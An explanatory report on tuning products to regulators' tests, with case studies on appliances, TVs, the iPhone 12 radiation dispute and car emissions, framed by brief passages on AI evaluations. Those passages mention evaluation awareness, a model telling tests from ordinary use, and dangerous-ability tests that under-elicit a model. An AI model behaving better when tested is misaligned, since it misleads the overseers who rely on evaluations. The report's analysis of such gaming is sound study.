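# Differing National AI Evaluations and the Tuning of Models to Each Regulator's Tests

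## What does it mean to tune a product to a regulator's test?

Governments limit how much radio energy a phone may send into its user's body, how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, and how much electricity a refrigerator may draw. Enforcing these limits requires tests, which can only imitate ordinary use and which manufacturers know in advance. Some manufacturers respond by improving the product, but others use test-specific tuning, which means adjusting the product to do better on the test without a matching improvement in ordinary use. Regulators and consumer groups have accused makers of household appliances and cars of doing this. Several governments now test the most capable AI models, each in its own way, which raises the question of whether AI developers could tune their models to these tests, perhaps with a different version for each country.

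### Harm, limit value and measurement protocol

The harm is the reason for the rule, such as wasted electricity or damaged lungs. The limit value is the number a product may not exceed, such as 4 watts per kilogram for the radio energy that body tissue absorbs from a phone. The measurement protocol is the full procedure for producing the figure that is compared with the limit, covering conditions, settings, sampling and scoring. Whether a product passes can depend as much on the protocol as on the limit, though public argument tends to be about limits.

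Oeko-Institut's *ANTICSS Final Report* (2021), from an EU-funded project that looked for manipulated test results in household appliances, gives measurements for a washing machine with a capacity of 10 kg. The European standard tests such a machine full and half full. On the 60°C programme it used 0.81 kilowatt-hours (kWh) with 10 kg of laundry and 0.55 kWh with 5 kg. It used 0.95 kWh with 6 kg, more than with a full drum, and 0.67 kWh with 3 kg. Under a hypothetical limit of 0.90 kWh per wash, the machine would pass a protocol that prescribes loads of 5 and 10 kg but fail one that prescribes 3 and 6 kg. Households wash loads of every size, so neither protocol is obviously wrong.

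This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

However, a gap between test results and everyday performance does not prove tuning, because some tests imitate everyday use poorly. The US refrigerator test runs in a room at 90°F (32°C) with the doors shut, on the theory that the extra heat makes up for door openings and warm food. *Refrigerator Policy and Test Procedures* (Harrington, 2024) cites a 1995 study which concluded that this test was unlikely to predict a single unit's energy consumption to within about 40 per cent. Even an honest manufacturer's refrigerator will therefore use a different amount of energy than its label states. A charge of tuning needs further evidence that the manufacturer designed the product around the test.

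### Who tests, and when

Under type approval, an authority or a laboratory acting for it tests samples of a product model, and the model may go on sale only after official approval. Under self-certification, the manufacturer runs the prescribed test and declares the result. For example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, explains in *Does VW "Cheatergate" Testing Issue Apply to Some of Our Televisions, Too?* that American television makers must test and report the energy use of every model they sell. Market surveillance comes later, when authorities check products already on sale or in use. Oeko-Institut cites a European Commission estimate that 10 to 25 per cent of products on the EU market do not fully comply with energy labelling rules. But inspectors normally repeat the official protocol, and a product tuned to that protocol will pass it again.

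Countries that sell to one another can also agree on a harmonised test, which is a measurement protocol they all use. Mutual acceptance is a looser arrangement, in which a country accepts test results produced abroad but still makes its own decision about the product. Countries can reach different results from the same measurements. The global refrigerator test of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, takes readings at 16°C and 32°C, and each country can use them to calculate a figure for its own climate. The Australian Government (2019) dropped its regional refrigerator test in favour of international standards.

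### The same vocabulary for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluation is a set of tasks or probes that measures what such a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might pose laboratory problems to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Another might send it harmful requests and count the refusals. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a filter that blocks certain answers. Elicitation is prompting and configuring a model so that a test shows what it can do. It matters because a model may fail a task when asked once in plain words but succeed with better instructions, software tools or more attempts.

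Two testers using identical questions can get different results if their measurement protocols differ, for example if one switches off the safeguards or allows ten attempts where the other allows one. Appliance makers have a simpler incentive than AI developers, since they nearly always want a low energy figure. An AI developer would like a high score on a test of safeguards but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If a dangerous-abilities test fails to bring out everything the model can do, the model looks safer than it is. One precaution is a held-out test, made of items the developer has never seen, which is roughly like testing a washing machine with an unannounced 6 kg load.

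### Five degrees of tuning

Manufacturers' responses to a test range from welcome to fraudulent, and can be divided into five degrees: making real improvements, using permitted tolerances, calibrating to the tested conditions, detecting the test, and configuring the product separately for each jurisdiction.

The regulator hopes for real improvement. When the US Energy Star label for televisions began in 1998, sets could draw 25 watts while switched off. The programme helped to bring that below 1 watt for most sets, and the saving occurred in homes as well as in the laboratory. But even a real improvement may be limited to the conditions the test covers. *Reality TV* (Preiser, Seminario and Hardy, 2024) describes how standby power later climbed back to between 10 and 30 watts in many sets that could be woken by a command from a phone or smart speaker. The old test did not switch those functions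 on, so it did not record the increase.

Every protocol also leaves some room, as a margin for measurement error or as choices about the set-up, and a manufacturer can use all of it. One European standard requires laboratories to remove any oven parts that the user instructions describe as inessential before they measure the oven's volume. Oeko-Institut found an oven whose manual contained a yoghurt recipe that called for taking out the shelf guides. Because of the recipe, the oven was measured without the guides, at 71 litres instead of 62. In the same project, a dishwasher's maker had told only test laboratories to remove a rack and rearrange the fittings, which made room for 16 place settings. As sold, the machine held 12 and used 29 per cent more electricity per place setting. The researchers classed the dishwasher as circumvention and the oven as borderline, because oven owners had received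 the same instructions as the laboratories.

Calibration means that a design performs best under the tested conditions and worse, or at least no better, under others. It need not involve any trick, because a manufacturer whose product faces only one test will naturally optimise for that test. Harrington cites a 1995 comparison by Bansal and Krüger, who concluded that refrigerators from different regions are optimised for their home region's test procedure. This is the earliest hint in the appliance record that different national tests produce different products.

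Televisions are the best-documented case of calibration, though a disputed one. The official US test measured a set's power use while it played a ten-minute video clip. According to Display Daily's *LG & Samsung Accused of Gaming Energy Tests*, scenes in that clip changed about every 2.29 seconds, compared with 3.89 seconds in NRDC's clip of typical programmes. LG and Samsung sets had a feature that dims the screen when the picture changes quickly. In laboratory tests for NRDC's *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected*, the feature cut an LG set's power use by 58 per cent on the official clip and 13 per cent on the typical one. The effect was smaller on Samsung's sets. NRDC also found that LG, Samsung and Vizio sets turned off their energy-saving features when the viewer changed the picture mode, with little or no warning. One Samsung model used the equivalent of 142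 kWh a year on the official clip, 228 kWh without automatic brightness control, 329 kWh without the dimming feature as well, and 389 kWh on a clip in a newer high-contrast format.

Samsung denied that it had designed the feature to cheat and said that the dimming responds to many kinds of fast-moving content. LG took "great exception" to the charge of exploiting a loophole, according to Next TV's *Samsung, LG, Vizio Accused of Exploiting TV Energy Standards*, and the industry's trade association said that viewers can and do use the tested settings. NRDC conceded in *Are Leading TV Manufacturers Exploiting Weaknesses in the Federal Energy-Use Test* that the conduct may not be illegal. The defence has some merit. A 13 per cent saving on ordinary programmes is real, and a European set with a similar feature gained nothing from it on the label, because the maker declared 110 watts even though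 the set's power fell from about 95 to 85 watts during the official clip. Still, a label that credits a 58 per cent cut misinforms the buyer of a set that saves 13 per cent on ordinary programmes, whatever the engineers intended. The US Energy Department adopted a new test procedure (Federal Register, 2023) under which laboratories disable motion-based dimming.

Manufacturers could tune to the old television test in an even plainer way, because it measured brightness at the centre of the screen. Preiser and colleagues point out that an evenly lit screen can emit twice as much light overall as one with dark edges and the same brightness in the middle, so the test favoured dim, unevenly lit sets. In one study, only 22 per cent of participants left their television in the default picture setting with automatic brightness control on.

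Detection requires a product that responds to signs of the test itself. A defeat device is a design element that recognises test-like conditions and makes the product behave better in them than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel software is the famous example. Harrington reports that one supplier's refrigerator turned off its internal heaters only when the room was between 88°F and 92°F and nobody opened the door. The US test takes place at 90°F with the doors shut, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

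The LG refrigerators that Choice, an Australian consumer organisation, tested in 2010 are a less clear-cut case. Choice found that one side-by-side model used far more electricity than the 738 kWh a year stated on its label. The label figure came from an energy-saving mode that switched on when the door had stayed shut for a sustained period. According to Choice's *LG fridges*, the conditions that activated it included those of the energy test. With the mode disabled, LG's later tests gave 820 kWh, according to CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers*, while Choice measured 876 kWh, as Avenell reported in the trade press. LG offered buyers A$331.20 each, which Consumer Reports' *Choice magazine finds energy-use issues with some LG refrigerators* (2010) explains as the cost of the extra electricity over 12 years at 20 cents per kWh. That works out at 138 kWh a year, the difference between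 the label and Choice's measurement.

LG's Australian marketing director told a radio programme that the company had not deliberately broken the law, according to Dynamic Business. No court ruled on this. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) was concerned that LG may have misled the public, and accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from LG that included a promise to disable any energy-saving feature during tests. It is unclear whether the mode counts as test detection, because a refrigerator's door stays shut in a laboratory but also in a house whose owners are on holiday. Choice accepted that the mode saved energy in such a house, though it caused large temperature swings in the freezer. Legal definitions differ on cases like this. EU ecodesign rules published from 2019 onwards ban products designed to detect a test and alter their performance in response. The IEC's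 definition instead covers any component or software that makes the measurements unrepresentative of normal use, which would seem to include LG's mode regardless of what the refrigerator was built to recognise.

Unlike an appliance, an AI model may learn during training to tell a test from ordinary use, even if no engineer wrote code for that purpose. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

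A jurisdiction-specific configuration is a version or setting that is active only in one country or legal area, such as the software update that Apple issued for the iPhone 12 in France in 2023. It is the last of the five degrees but not necessarily the worst. It may be an open and lawful response to a local rule, and may even make the product safer there. It can also involve any of the other four degrees, such as a real improvement in one market and mere calibration in another.

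It is hard to say how often manufacturers go beyond real improvement. Oeko-Institut and its partners tested 24 appliance models, and six showed some form of the behaviour. The researchers classed the dishwasher as circumvention and the other five as borderline. They had chosen the models because they looked suspicious, so the results cannot give a rate for the whole market. They attributed most of the cases they detected to settings fixed in advance or changes made by hand, rather than to a product automatically recognising the test. They could not establish whether the washing machine, one of the borderline models, was simply most efficient near the two official loads or had a sensor that recognised them.

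### Why software matters

For decades, many frost-free refrigerators defrosted on a mechanical timer that counted the compressor's running hours and worked the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Computers now control most mainstream and expensive models. They monitor room temperature, door openings and frost, and Harrington writes that they can easily detect when they are in a test laboratory, particularly if the procedure is simple and never changes. Defrosting less often when nobody opens the door does save energy, but the readings that make this possible are also enough to identify a test.

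Software is also cheaper to tune than hardware. Thicker insulation is permanent and adds to the price of every unit, while a software rule costs almost nothing to copy. A manufacturer can therefore afford a rule for each test it faces, and Volkswagen's code had room for as many as ten test profiles, according to UC San Diego. The manufacturer can also change the rule after the sale, or set it in advance to change. Oeko-Institut describes a possible appliance that runs economically for as many cycles as an inspector is likely to try and then switches to a less economical programme, though the project did not test for one. A frontier model is entirely software, and its developer usually runs it on its own servers. The developer can therefore add a filter or an instruction that applies only to users in one country without new hardware, and can withdraw it the same day.

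## What happened when countries tested phone radiation differently?

In 2023, after a dispute with the French regulator, Apple changed how one of its phones behaved in France but not in the rest of the European Union. The two agreed on the radiation limit and disagreed only about how a laboratory should test a phone that adjusts its own transmitting power.

### Two limits that do not convert

The specific absorption rate (SAR) is the rate at which a user's body absorbs energy from a phone's radio waves, in watts per kilogram of tissue (W/kg). The European limits come from guidelines that the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection issued in 1998. The commission considered only proven effects, chiefly the heating of tissue, and added a safety factor of 50, according to *Dossier de presse* (2017), a briefing from France's radio frequency agency, ANFR. A phone somewhat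 over the limit therefore breaks the rules, but nobody has shown that it injures its user.

Laboratories measure SAR with a phantom, which is a model of a head or body filled with liquid that absorbs radio energy as human tissue does. They place the phone against it and record the absorption with a sensor while the phone transmits continuously at full power for six minutes. ANFR estimates that in ordinary use a phone transmits for only about half of a voice call and rarely more than 10 per cent of the time when handling data, and seldom needs full power except where coverage is poor.

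The US limit for most of the body is 1.6 W/kg, averaged over any 1-gram cube of tissue, according to *Radiofrequency radiation exposure limits* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules. The EU limit for the head and trunk is 2 W/kg, averaged over 10 grams. The EU limit for limbs is 4 W/kg, and the US applies the same figure to the hands, wrists, feet, ankles and outer ears.

The limit of 1.6 is a fifth lower than the limit of 2, but how strict each one is also depends on the mass of tissue over which absorption is averaged. A gram of tissue is a cube about 1 cm across, and 10 grams is a cube a little over 2 cm across. Absorption is uneven and usually peaks close to the antenna. The small cube can fit entirely inside this hot spot, while the large one includes surrounding tissue that absorbs less, so its average is lower.

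A reply to NicoleC08 (2021) on Apple's user forum quotes the company's published values for the iPhone 12 Pro. For the head, model A2341 has a SAR of 1.16 W/kg over 1 gram and 0.99 W/kg over 10 grams. A shopper who saw only these numbers might think they came from two phones and that the second was safer. The first figure is 73 per cent of the US limit, and the second is 50 per cent of the European one. If both figures describe the same transmission, Apple could raise the power by 38 per cent before reaching the US limit and could double it before reaching the European limit, so the US rule allows this phone about a third less power. The ratio between the two figures depends on how concentrated the absorption is, which varies with the antenna, so no fixed factor converts one country's figure into the other's.

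### How far from the body?

The separation distance is the gap between the phone and the phantom. SAR falls steeply as the gap widens, and ANFR's rule of thumb is that SAR is about twice as high in contact with the phantom as at 5 mm. Apple's *On-Device RF Exposure Statement* lists the company's separation distances as zero for the head and 5 mm for the torso.

Until April 2016, manufacturers selling in Europe could choose any distance from 0 to 25 mm for the trunk test. A 1999 directive let them define the recommended conditions of use for each phone, and they did not always have to tell the user which distance they had chosen. A manufacturer could therefore lower its figure by choosing a greater distance, without changing the phone. In the terms used for appliances, this was an unusually generous permitted tolerance.

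ANFR began checking trunk values in 2012 because people using headsets and mobile data no longer held their phones only to the ear. Its inspectors took phones from shops without warning. At the distances the manufacturers had chosen, all 227 trunk measurements up to 2016 were under 2 W/kg. ANFR also had laboratories measure phones at distances it chose itself. At 5 mm, 137 phones had a median of 1.32 W/kg. In contact with the phantom, 272 phones had a median of 2.9 W/kg, and more than half exceeded 2 W/kg, the limit that applied at the manufacturers' distances.

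The 2015 figures became the best known. ANSES, the French agency for health and safety, cited them in a 2016 report on children's exposure, which Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes. Of 95 phones measured in contact with the body, 89 per cent exceeded 2 W/kg and 25 per cent exceeded 4 W/kg. A physician, Marc Arazi, then requested the underlying data, with the support of the French commission on access to official documents, and ANFR published its measurements in June 2017. The newspaper's heading called 89 per cent of the phones non-compliant, which was legally wrong. ANFR pointed out that it could judge compliance only at the distance the manufacturer specified. France correctly used the measurements as evidence against the protocol.

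France had already objected to the European test standard, EN 50566, in July 2014. The European Commission agreed in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/537* (2016) that the standard failed to meet the EU's safety requirements. It kept the standard in use but added a warning that laboratories must test phones in contact with the limbs and no more than "a few millimetres" from the trunk. A guidance document set the maximum distance from the trunk at 5 mm. ANFR applied this limit to phones whose approval files were dated after 25 April 2016, which reached French shops from about the start of 2017.

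France objected again in September 2020, this time to the 5 mm test distance. In a note published with the European Commission's *Formal Objection against EN 50566:2017* (2020), it argued that people now carry phones in their clothing while the phones exchange data with watches and headsets. It asked for trunk measurements at 0 mm, as ANSES had recommended the year before. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, made that change in October 2025 in its *Product standard to demonstrate the compliance of wireless communication devices* (2025). The superseded version can remain in use until October 2028. The limit for the trunk stayed at 2 W/kg throughout, but a phone that would once have passed at 25 mm will have to pass in contact with the body.

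### The iPhone 12 in the laboratory

Apple launched the iPhone 12, one of its first 5G phones, in the EU in October 2020. The phone had a function called Body Detect, which switches to an "on-body" state and lowers the transmitting power when the sensors detect movement. When the phone is still, the software allows more power. This is sensible for a phone lying on a table, which can use the extra power to hold a weak signal while nobody is touching it. But a phone clamped to a phantom for testing is also still, so the software allows more power then too.

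The European Commission later set out the whole case in the recitals (numbered reasons) of a decision. Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, reprints it in English in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025). According to Apple, the phone passed an ANFR test at 5 mm in December 2021. In July 2022 (August, according to a footnote in the decision), CETECOM, an accredited laboratory working for ANFR, measured a limb value of 5.615 W/kg with the phone in contact with the phantom. This was 40 per cent above the limit of 4 W/kg.

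The laboratory had not accounted for Body Detect. ANFR said this was because Apple had not mentioned a motion sensor or a power-control algorithm in its technical documentation. ANFR asks manufacturers for the full technical file before a test and expects it to describe any such algorithm. It then takes the algorithm into account only if the phone remains safe under reasonably foreseeable use. Apple replied that the laboratory had clamped the phone so tightly that Body Detect might not have switched on, and that testers needed Apple's engineering tools to get accurate results.

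Apple proposed a new procedure in February 2023, which the Commission calls protocol 1. The phone would sit 1 mm from the phantom, and an attached proprietary motor would vibrate it so that Body Detect registered movement. A special configuration would ensure that only one chosen antenna transmitted. ANFR refused because it expected absorption to be highest at 0 mm and doubted that a phone with a motor strapped to it resembled real use. It also could not tell how the antenna configuration would affect the reading, and thought the configuration could be "an artificial way to pass the test".

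In June Apple suggested protocol 2, in which the phone would touch the phantom and the tester would press the phone's volume button every 20 seconds to trigger Body Detect. The tester could select the phone's antenna by positioning that of the network simulator, the test equipment that imitates a mobile network. ANFR accepted this version. In August CETECOM ran it on different samples and measured 5.740 W/kg. ANFR's laboratory, which lacked accreditation for this standard, tested another sample the same way, and it also failed. The phone also exceeded the limit when ANFR simulated use in two other EU countries.

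On 12 September 2023 ANFR ordered the iPhone 12 off the French market. The phone's radiation value for the trunk, measured at 5 mm, was within the limit. ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023) reports that the agency told Apple to correct the phones already in use or recall them, and sent officers to check that shops had stopped selling the model. ANFR said that manufacturers usually supply a software update in such cases, and that it resorted to a ban because Apple had repeatedly refused to do so.

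Phones from other manufacturers have also failed the limb test. In ANFR's *Résultats 2023 des contrôles de surveillance du marché des téléphones mobiles* (2025), five of the 79 phones checked for limb SAR exceeded 4 W/kg. Including trunk failures, seven models needed correction that year. Five received software updates, including the iPhone 12 and phones from Xiaomi and Motorola, and two were recalled. The highest limb value in ANFR's *Résultats 2024 des contrôles de surveillance du marché des terminaux mobiles* (2025) was 7.05 W/kg, well above Apple's.

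### An update that worked only on French networks

After the ban, Apple prepared an update that kept the phone permanently in its on-body state. ANFR's *Apple iPhone 12* (2023) reports that the limb value fell to 3.94 W/kg, which is 0.06 W/kg below the limit. The test standard allows a measurement uncertainty of up to 30 per cent. ANFR asked Apple to send the update to all iPhone 12 users, but on 4 October Apple told the agency that the update would work only in France.

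Apple released the correction on 25 October as part of iOS 17.1, a new version of the iPhone's operating system. It took effect only when the phone was using a mobile network in France. According to a footnote in the Spanish text of the European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2025/1760 de la Comisión* (2025), the iPhone 12 can detect which country it is in, so its operating system can vary the transmitting power by country. On that description, a phone taken from Lille to Brussels would have returned to its old behaviour after crossing the border.

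At first, the correction had no effect in the French overseas territories of Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana, Réunion, Mayotte or Saint-Martin. ANFR therefore allowed sales to resume on 26 October only in mainland France, according to its *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in mainland France* (2023). With iOS 17.2, Apple extended the correction to the overseas territories covered by the ban, and ANFR lifted the remaining restrictions on 15 December, according to its *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France* (2023).

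This is a clear example of a jurisdiction-specific configuration, and Apple was open about it. The company considered the phone compliant and the French order groundless, so in its view it had no reason to reduce the phone's power for customers elsewhere. Apple's *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* says the correction may slightly weaken performance where the signal is poor and the phone is off the body, though most users should notice nothing.

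France had the same SAR limit, standard and directive as every other EU country. The only difference was that the French authority, ANFR, had tested the phone and ordered a correction. ANFR's further tests confirmed that the phone's behaviour had not changed elsewhere in the EU, so people there kept a phone that had failed a test their own countries recognised.

### Ireland's objection and the ruling

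A country that takes such a measure under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive must notify the others, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, every member state must restrict the product without delay. If somebody does, the Commission must decide whether the measure is justified. France notified its measure on 5 October 2023 and kept the notification open after sales resumed, because the correction did not reach the rest of the single market, as ANFR's *Specific Absorption Rate* (2025) explains.

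Ireland's communications regulator, ComReg, objected on 24 October. It relied on documents from Apple and said it had not tested the phone itself. The documents included test results from a notified body, an organisation designated under EU law to assess products, which showed the phone within the limb limit. ComReg also asked the Commission to examine the French testing and provide a common position for all the national authorities. The request was reasonable, since accredited testers had reached opposite results.

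ANFR argued that an objection with no investigation behind it should not count. The Commission acknowledged that the objection contained no technical justification, but found that the law requires no particular form, so a bare objection was enough to start the procedure. The objection delayed any Union-wide action. Without it, the other countries would have had to act once the deadline passed on 3 January 2024, but the Commission did not rule until 19 August 2025.

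It found that, for SAR measurements, EN 50566 refers laboratories to a 2010 standard that contains no method for phones with advanced functions like those of the iPhone 12. The regulator therefore negotiated a protocol for this phone with the company it was investigating. Although the limits and the standard were harmonised, there was no harmonised test for a device that changes its own behaviour.

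The Commission then sided with ANFR on the vibrating motor. Apple had argued that a manufacturer of SAR testing equipment recommended its proprietary tool. The Commission replied that the recommendation was not binding and that a tool with an undisclosed algorithm is unsuitable for an independent evaluation. It said the tool did not guarantee foreseeable conditions of use or give market surveillance "the necessary transparency and independence". US rules similarly require companies to demonstrate compliance with the SAR limits "in a manner that facilitates independent assessment". Apple's difficulty was real, though, because the manufacturer knows best how its sensor works, and a tester without that knowledge may measure a state that seldom occurs in use. AI developers could make the same argument about tests of their models.

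Apple also disputed the results of protocol 2, saying that CETECOM should not have added the 4G and 5G values because the two signals did not overlap in space. Laboratories do add them as a first step. ANFR describes the sum as a deliberate overestimate, to be followed by a more precise scan if it exceeds the limit. CETECOM settled the point by confirming that the phone exceeded the limit on 4G alone. Apple also complained that the phone's position had prevented the tester from pressing the volume buttons. The Commission answered that Apple had offered no "irrefutable evidence" of this and that the laboratory had reported no such problem. The standard allowed any test distance from 0 to 5 mm, but the Commission held that testers should use the worst case.

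The ruling also covered where Apple had to fix the phone. Article 40(3) of the directive requires a manufacturer to correct a non-compliant product throughout the Union. The Commission concluded that a software update counts as a correction only if it is available and working in every member state. An iPhone 12 running iOS 17.1 therefore remained non-compliant as long as the change operated only in France. The directive separately requires manufacturers to assess a device in all its possible configurations, which makes it hard to defend one that complies in only one country. The Commission also considered the cost to Apple, which was small because the company no longer sold the model in the EU and had already written the software.

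The operative text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025) declares the French measure justified and is addressed to the member states. When the decision was published on 1 September, Apple promised an EU-wide update within weeks, according to The Star's *Apple to lower iPhone 12 radio power across EU* (2025). Apple delivered the update with iOS 26, while maintaining that it disagreed with ANFR's testing. The rule applies only within the EU, and Apple describes the extension as covering EU countries and regions, so the configuration is still specific to a jurisdiction, though a much larger one than France.

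### Did the sensor fail, or the test?

Apple argues that Body Detect works in real use and that the French test failed to trigger it. On this view, a phone on a table may transmit at slightly higher power because it is not against anyone's body, and ANFR tested the phone in that state but judged it by the limits for contact with the body. Apple says that iPhones have used the function for more than a decade, that regulators around the world have accepted the phone, and that it gave ANFR several reports from independent laboratories showing that the function works. It adds that international standards allow testers to examine a power-control mechanism separately. American practice supports this, since SAR reports there can treat each situation that a phone can detect as a separate case with its own worst value.

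This defence fits the July 2022 test better than the August 2023 one, in which the laboratory followed a protocol that Apple had proposed. ANFR's *iPhone 12* (2023) reports that this protocol "regularly stimulated the device" to activate its power control, and that the phone still exceeded the limit in several frequency bands used in Europe. ANFR did not object to motion-based power control in principle, but it thought Apple had configured it badly, because the phone did not always reduce its power enough when it detected movement.

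In the limb tests, the phone measured 5.615 W/kg when nobody tried to trigger Body Detect, 5.740 W/kg under the protocol with the button presses, and 3.94 W/kg once the update held it in the on-body state. The first two figures are practically the same, given the measurement uncertainty, so the presses seem to have made no difference. If the update did nothing except hold the on-body state, the phone can hardly have been in that state for much of the August test. Either the presses did not reach the phone properly, as Apple claimed, or they did and Body Detect failed to respond. The published evidence does not show which happened, partly because Apple did not fully disclose to the Commission how its power control works.

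ANFR still has the stronger position on safety. The directive covers reasonably foreseeable use, and people sometimes keep a phone very still against the body, for instance when watching a film with it resting on a thigh. A phone that depends on a sensor to stay within the limit will exceed it whenever the sensor misses such a case, and the update removed that dependence.

None of this is evidence of cheating. By Apple's account, the iPhone 12 performed worse in the test than in ordinary use, whereas a defeat device makes a product perform better in tests. A company tuning its phone to the French protocol would have programmed it to lower its power when held motionless against a phantom, but Body Detect raised the power in that situation. The Commission made no finding of intent. If ANFR is right that Apple's technical file did not describe the sensor, that is the most awkward fact for Apple,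 but the omission worked against the company because it led the laboratory to test the phone as though it had no sensor.

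## How were cars tuned to pass emissions and fuel tests?

European cars performed much better in laboratory tests than in ordinary use. For carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises and falls with the fuel a car burns, manufacturers relied largely on tolerances that the test allowed. For nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm the lungs, Volkswagen used software that detected when a car was being tested.

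### Twenty minutes on rollers

A driving cycle is a set sequence of speeds that a driver follows, second by second, while the car stands on rollers in a laboratory. The rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, resist the wheels roughly as air and road would, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Every car follows the same sequence, so the results are comparable.

Europe tested cars on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until the WLTP began to replace it in 2017. The NEDC lasted 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 km. The car repeated a gentle urban pattern four times, then drove a faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. It stood still for roughly a quarter of the test. The laboratory had to be between 20 and 30°C, and the car's air conditioning stayed off. The main American cycle, the FTP-75, takes 1,877 seconds and covers nearly 18 km. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They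 Did It* that these speed profiles are public so that an independent party can repeat a test fairly. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly how their cars will be driven during the test.

The Committee on Climate Change (2015), which advises the British government, noted that the NEDC had last changed in the 1990s, that manufacturers mostly ran it themselves, and that nobody officially re-checked the results on the road. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2013), a research organisation, the NEDC was not originally designed to measure fuel consumption or CO2. This mattered more once governments attached money to the CO2 figure. France and Spain began to do so in 2008, Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010, according to the appendix to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*. In 2009 the EU also adopted binding CO2 targets for each manufacturer's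 new cars.

### What the tolerances were worth

The tuning could start before the car reached the laboratory. Engineers took it to a test track, let it roll in neutral from high speed and timed how quickly it slowed down. This coast-down test determined how much resistance the laboratory's rollers would apply. A car that rolled unusually far met less resistance, so it burned less fuel throughout the cycle. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2012) lists tyres with low rolling resistance and an optimised vehicle set-up among the flexibilities in the legislation, and the test track's properties as another source of difference.

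Carmakers had more room for adjustment in the laboratory. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) lists the running-in period of the test car, the tolerances of the instruments, the charge in the battery, special driving techniques, and pre-series parts that differed from those in production cars. If the battery is full, for instance, the engine does not have to recharge it. A practised driver can use the small permitted deviation from the prescribed speed to accelerate more gently. After the test, the manufacturer could declare a CO2 value up to 4 per cent below the measured value, a reduction of up to 5 g/km for a car measured at 125 g/km.

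Together, these margins were large. A TNO study for the European Commission attributed at least a third of the officially recorded CO2 reductions, or 9 g/km, to test flexibilities, according to the Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*. The ICCT estimated in 2015 that the laboratory margins alone explained more than half of the difference between official and everyday CO2 emissions. In slides on their measurements, Kadijk and Cuelenaere of TNO put the effect of test conditions at 10 to 24 per cent of measured CO2 on the same driving cycle.

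TNO (2016) compared the manufacturers' declared values with independent tests that followed the official NEDC procedure. The independent results were 20 g/km higher on the rollers alone, and TNO says the effects of test weight and of low rolling resistance in the coast-down add to that difference. Both sets of tests used the same cycle in a laboratory, so the difference must come from how the cars were prepared and how the testers used the rules, not from traffic, weather or aggressive driving. The average new car in the EU had an official value of 120 g/km in 2015, down from 170 g/km in 2001, according to the ICCT (2016).

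### A gap that kept growing

The ICCT measures everyday emissions with data from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log the distance they drive and the fuel they buy. Each litre of petrol per 100 km corresponds to 23.4 g/km of CO2, and each litre of diesel to 26.8 g/km. The gap is the percentage by which the drivers' figure exceeds the official one.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, report a gap that grew from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016, its peak under the NEDC. In an earlier ICCT series, which the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT* summarises, the gap grew from 8 per cent in 2001 to 38 per cent in 2014. Both series show the same upward trend, although their figures for a given year differ.

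A ninefold increase in the gap needs a cause that itself grew. A test that was simply unrealistic would produce a constant gap, and so would a constant bias in the sample. Drivers who log their fuel on a website are not a random sample, since they may drive more carefully than most people or may have signed up because their car uses a lot of fuel. In its 2013 analysis, the ICCT proposed three causes for the increase: more use of the test's flexibilities, more technology that helps in the test than on the road, and outside changes such as wider use of air conditioning. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car halts, are an example of the second, because the car is at a standstill for so much of the test. The increase was especially pronounced after 2007–2008, when several countries switched to CO2-based car taxes and the EU was introducing its mandatory rules. The first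 two causes fit that timing well, but air conditioning does not. The ICCT stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested illegal conduct.

In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) found that in 2018, when both tests were in use, cars' CO2 emissions on the road were 32.7 per cent above their NEDC values and 7.7 per cent above their WLTP values. They also calculated how the NEDC gap had affected climate policy. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions of the combustion-engine and hybrid cars in their data fell by 19.5 per cent, with the later figures converted to the NEDC, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8 per cent, from 172 to 162 g/km.

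### Did the buyers lose?

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) concluded that people whose cars used a third more fuel than the label stated still came out ahead on average. A manufacturer that must lower its CO2 figure can either improve its cars, which is expensive, or game the test, which is cheaper. If competition forces it to pass the saving on, cars cost less than they would have under honest compliance. The misleading label offsets some of that benefit, because some people buy a car they would have rejected had they known its true fuel consumption.

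To measure the gaming, the economists estimated each model's real fuel consumption from records of drivers' visits to the pump. A single visit is weak evidence, because drivers and their journeys differ. The economists separated the variation due to the vehicle from the variation between drivers and between one driver's visits, then compared the resulting ratings with the official ones. They also included the gaming in simulations of the car market. According to a summary by Reynaert and Sallee, the loss from buyers' mistaken choices was about a tenth of the gain from lower prices under a significant range of assumptions.

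This result depends on the savings reaching the buyer, and it comes from a calibrated model rather than observed prices in a market without gaming. It also covers only buyers, while the extra CO2 harms people who never bought the car, whom the limit exists to protect. A regulator may care more about another finding, that the CO2 policy roughly tripled the private benefit to a firm that gamed while all its competitors were honest. A stricter limit therefore raises the reward for tuning as well as for real improvement.

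### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

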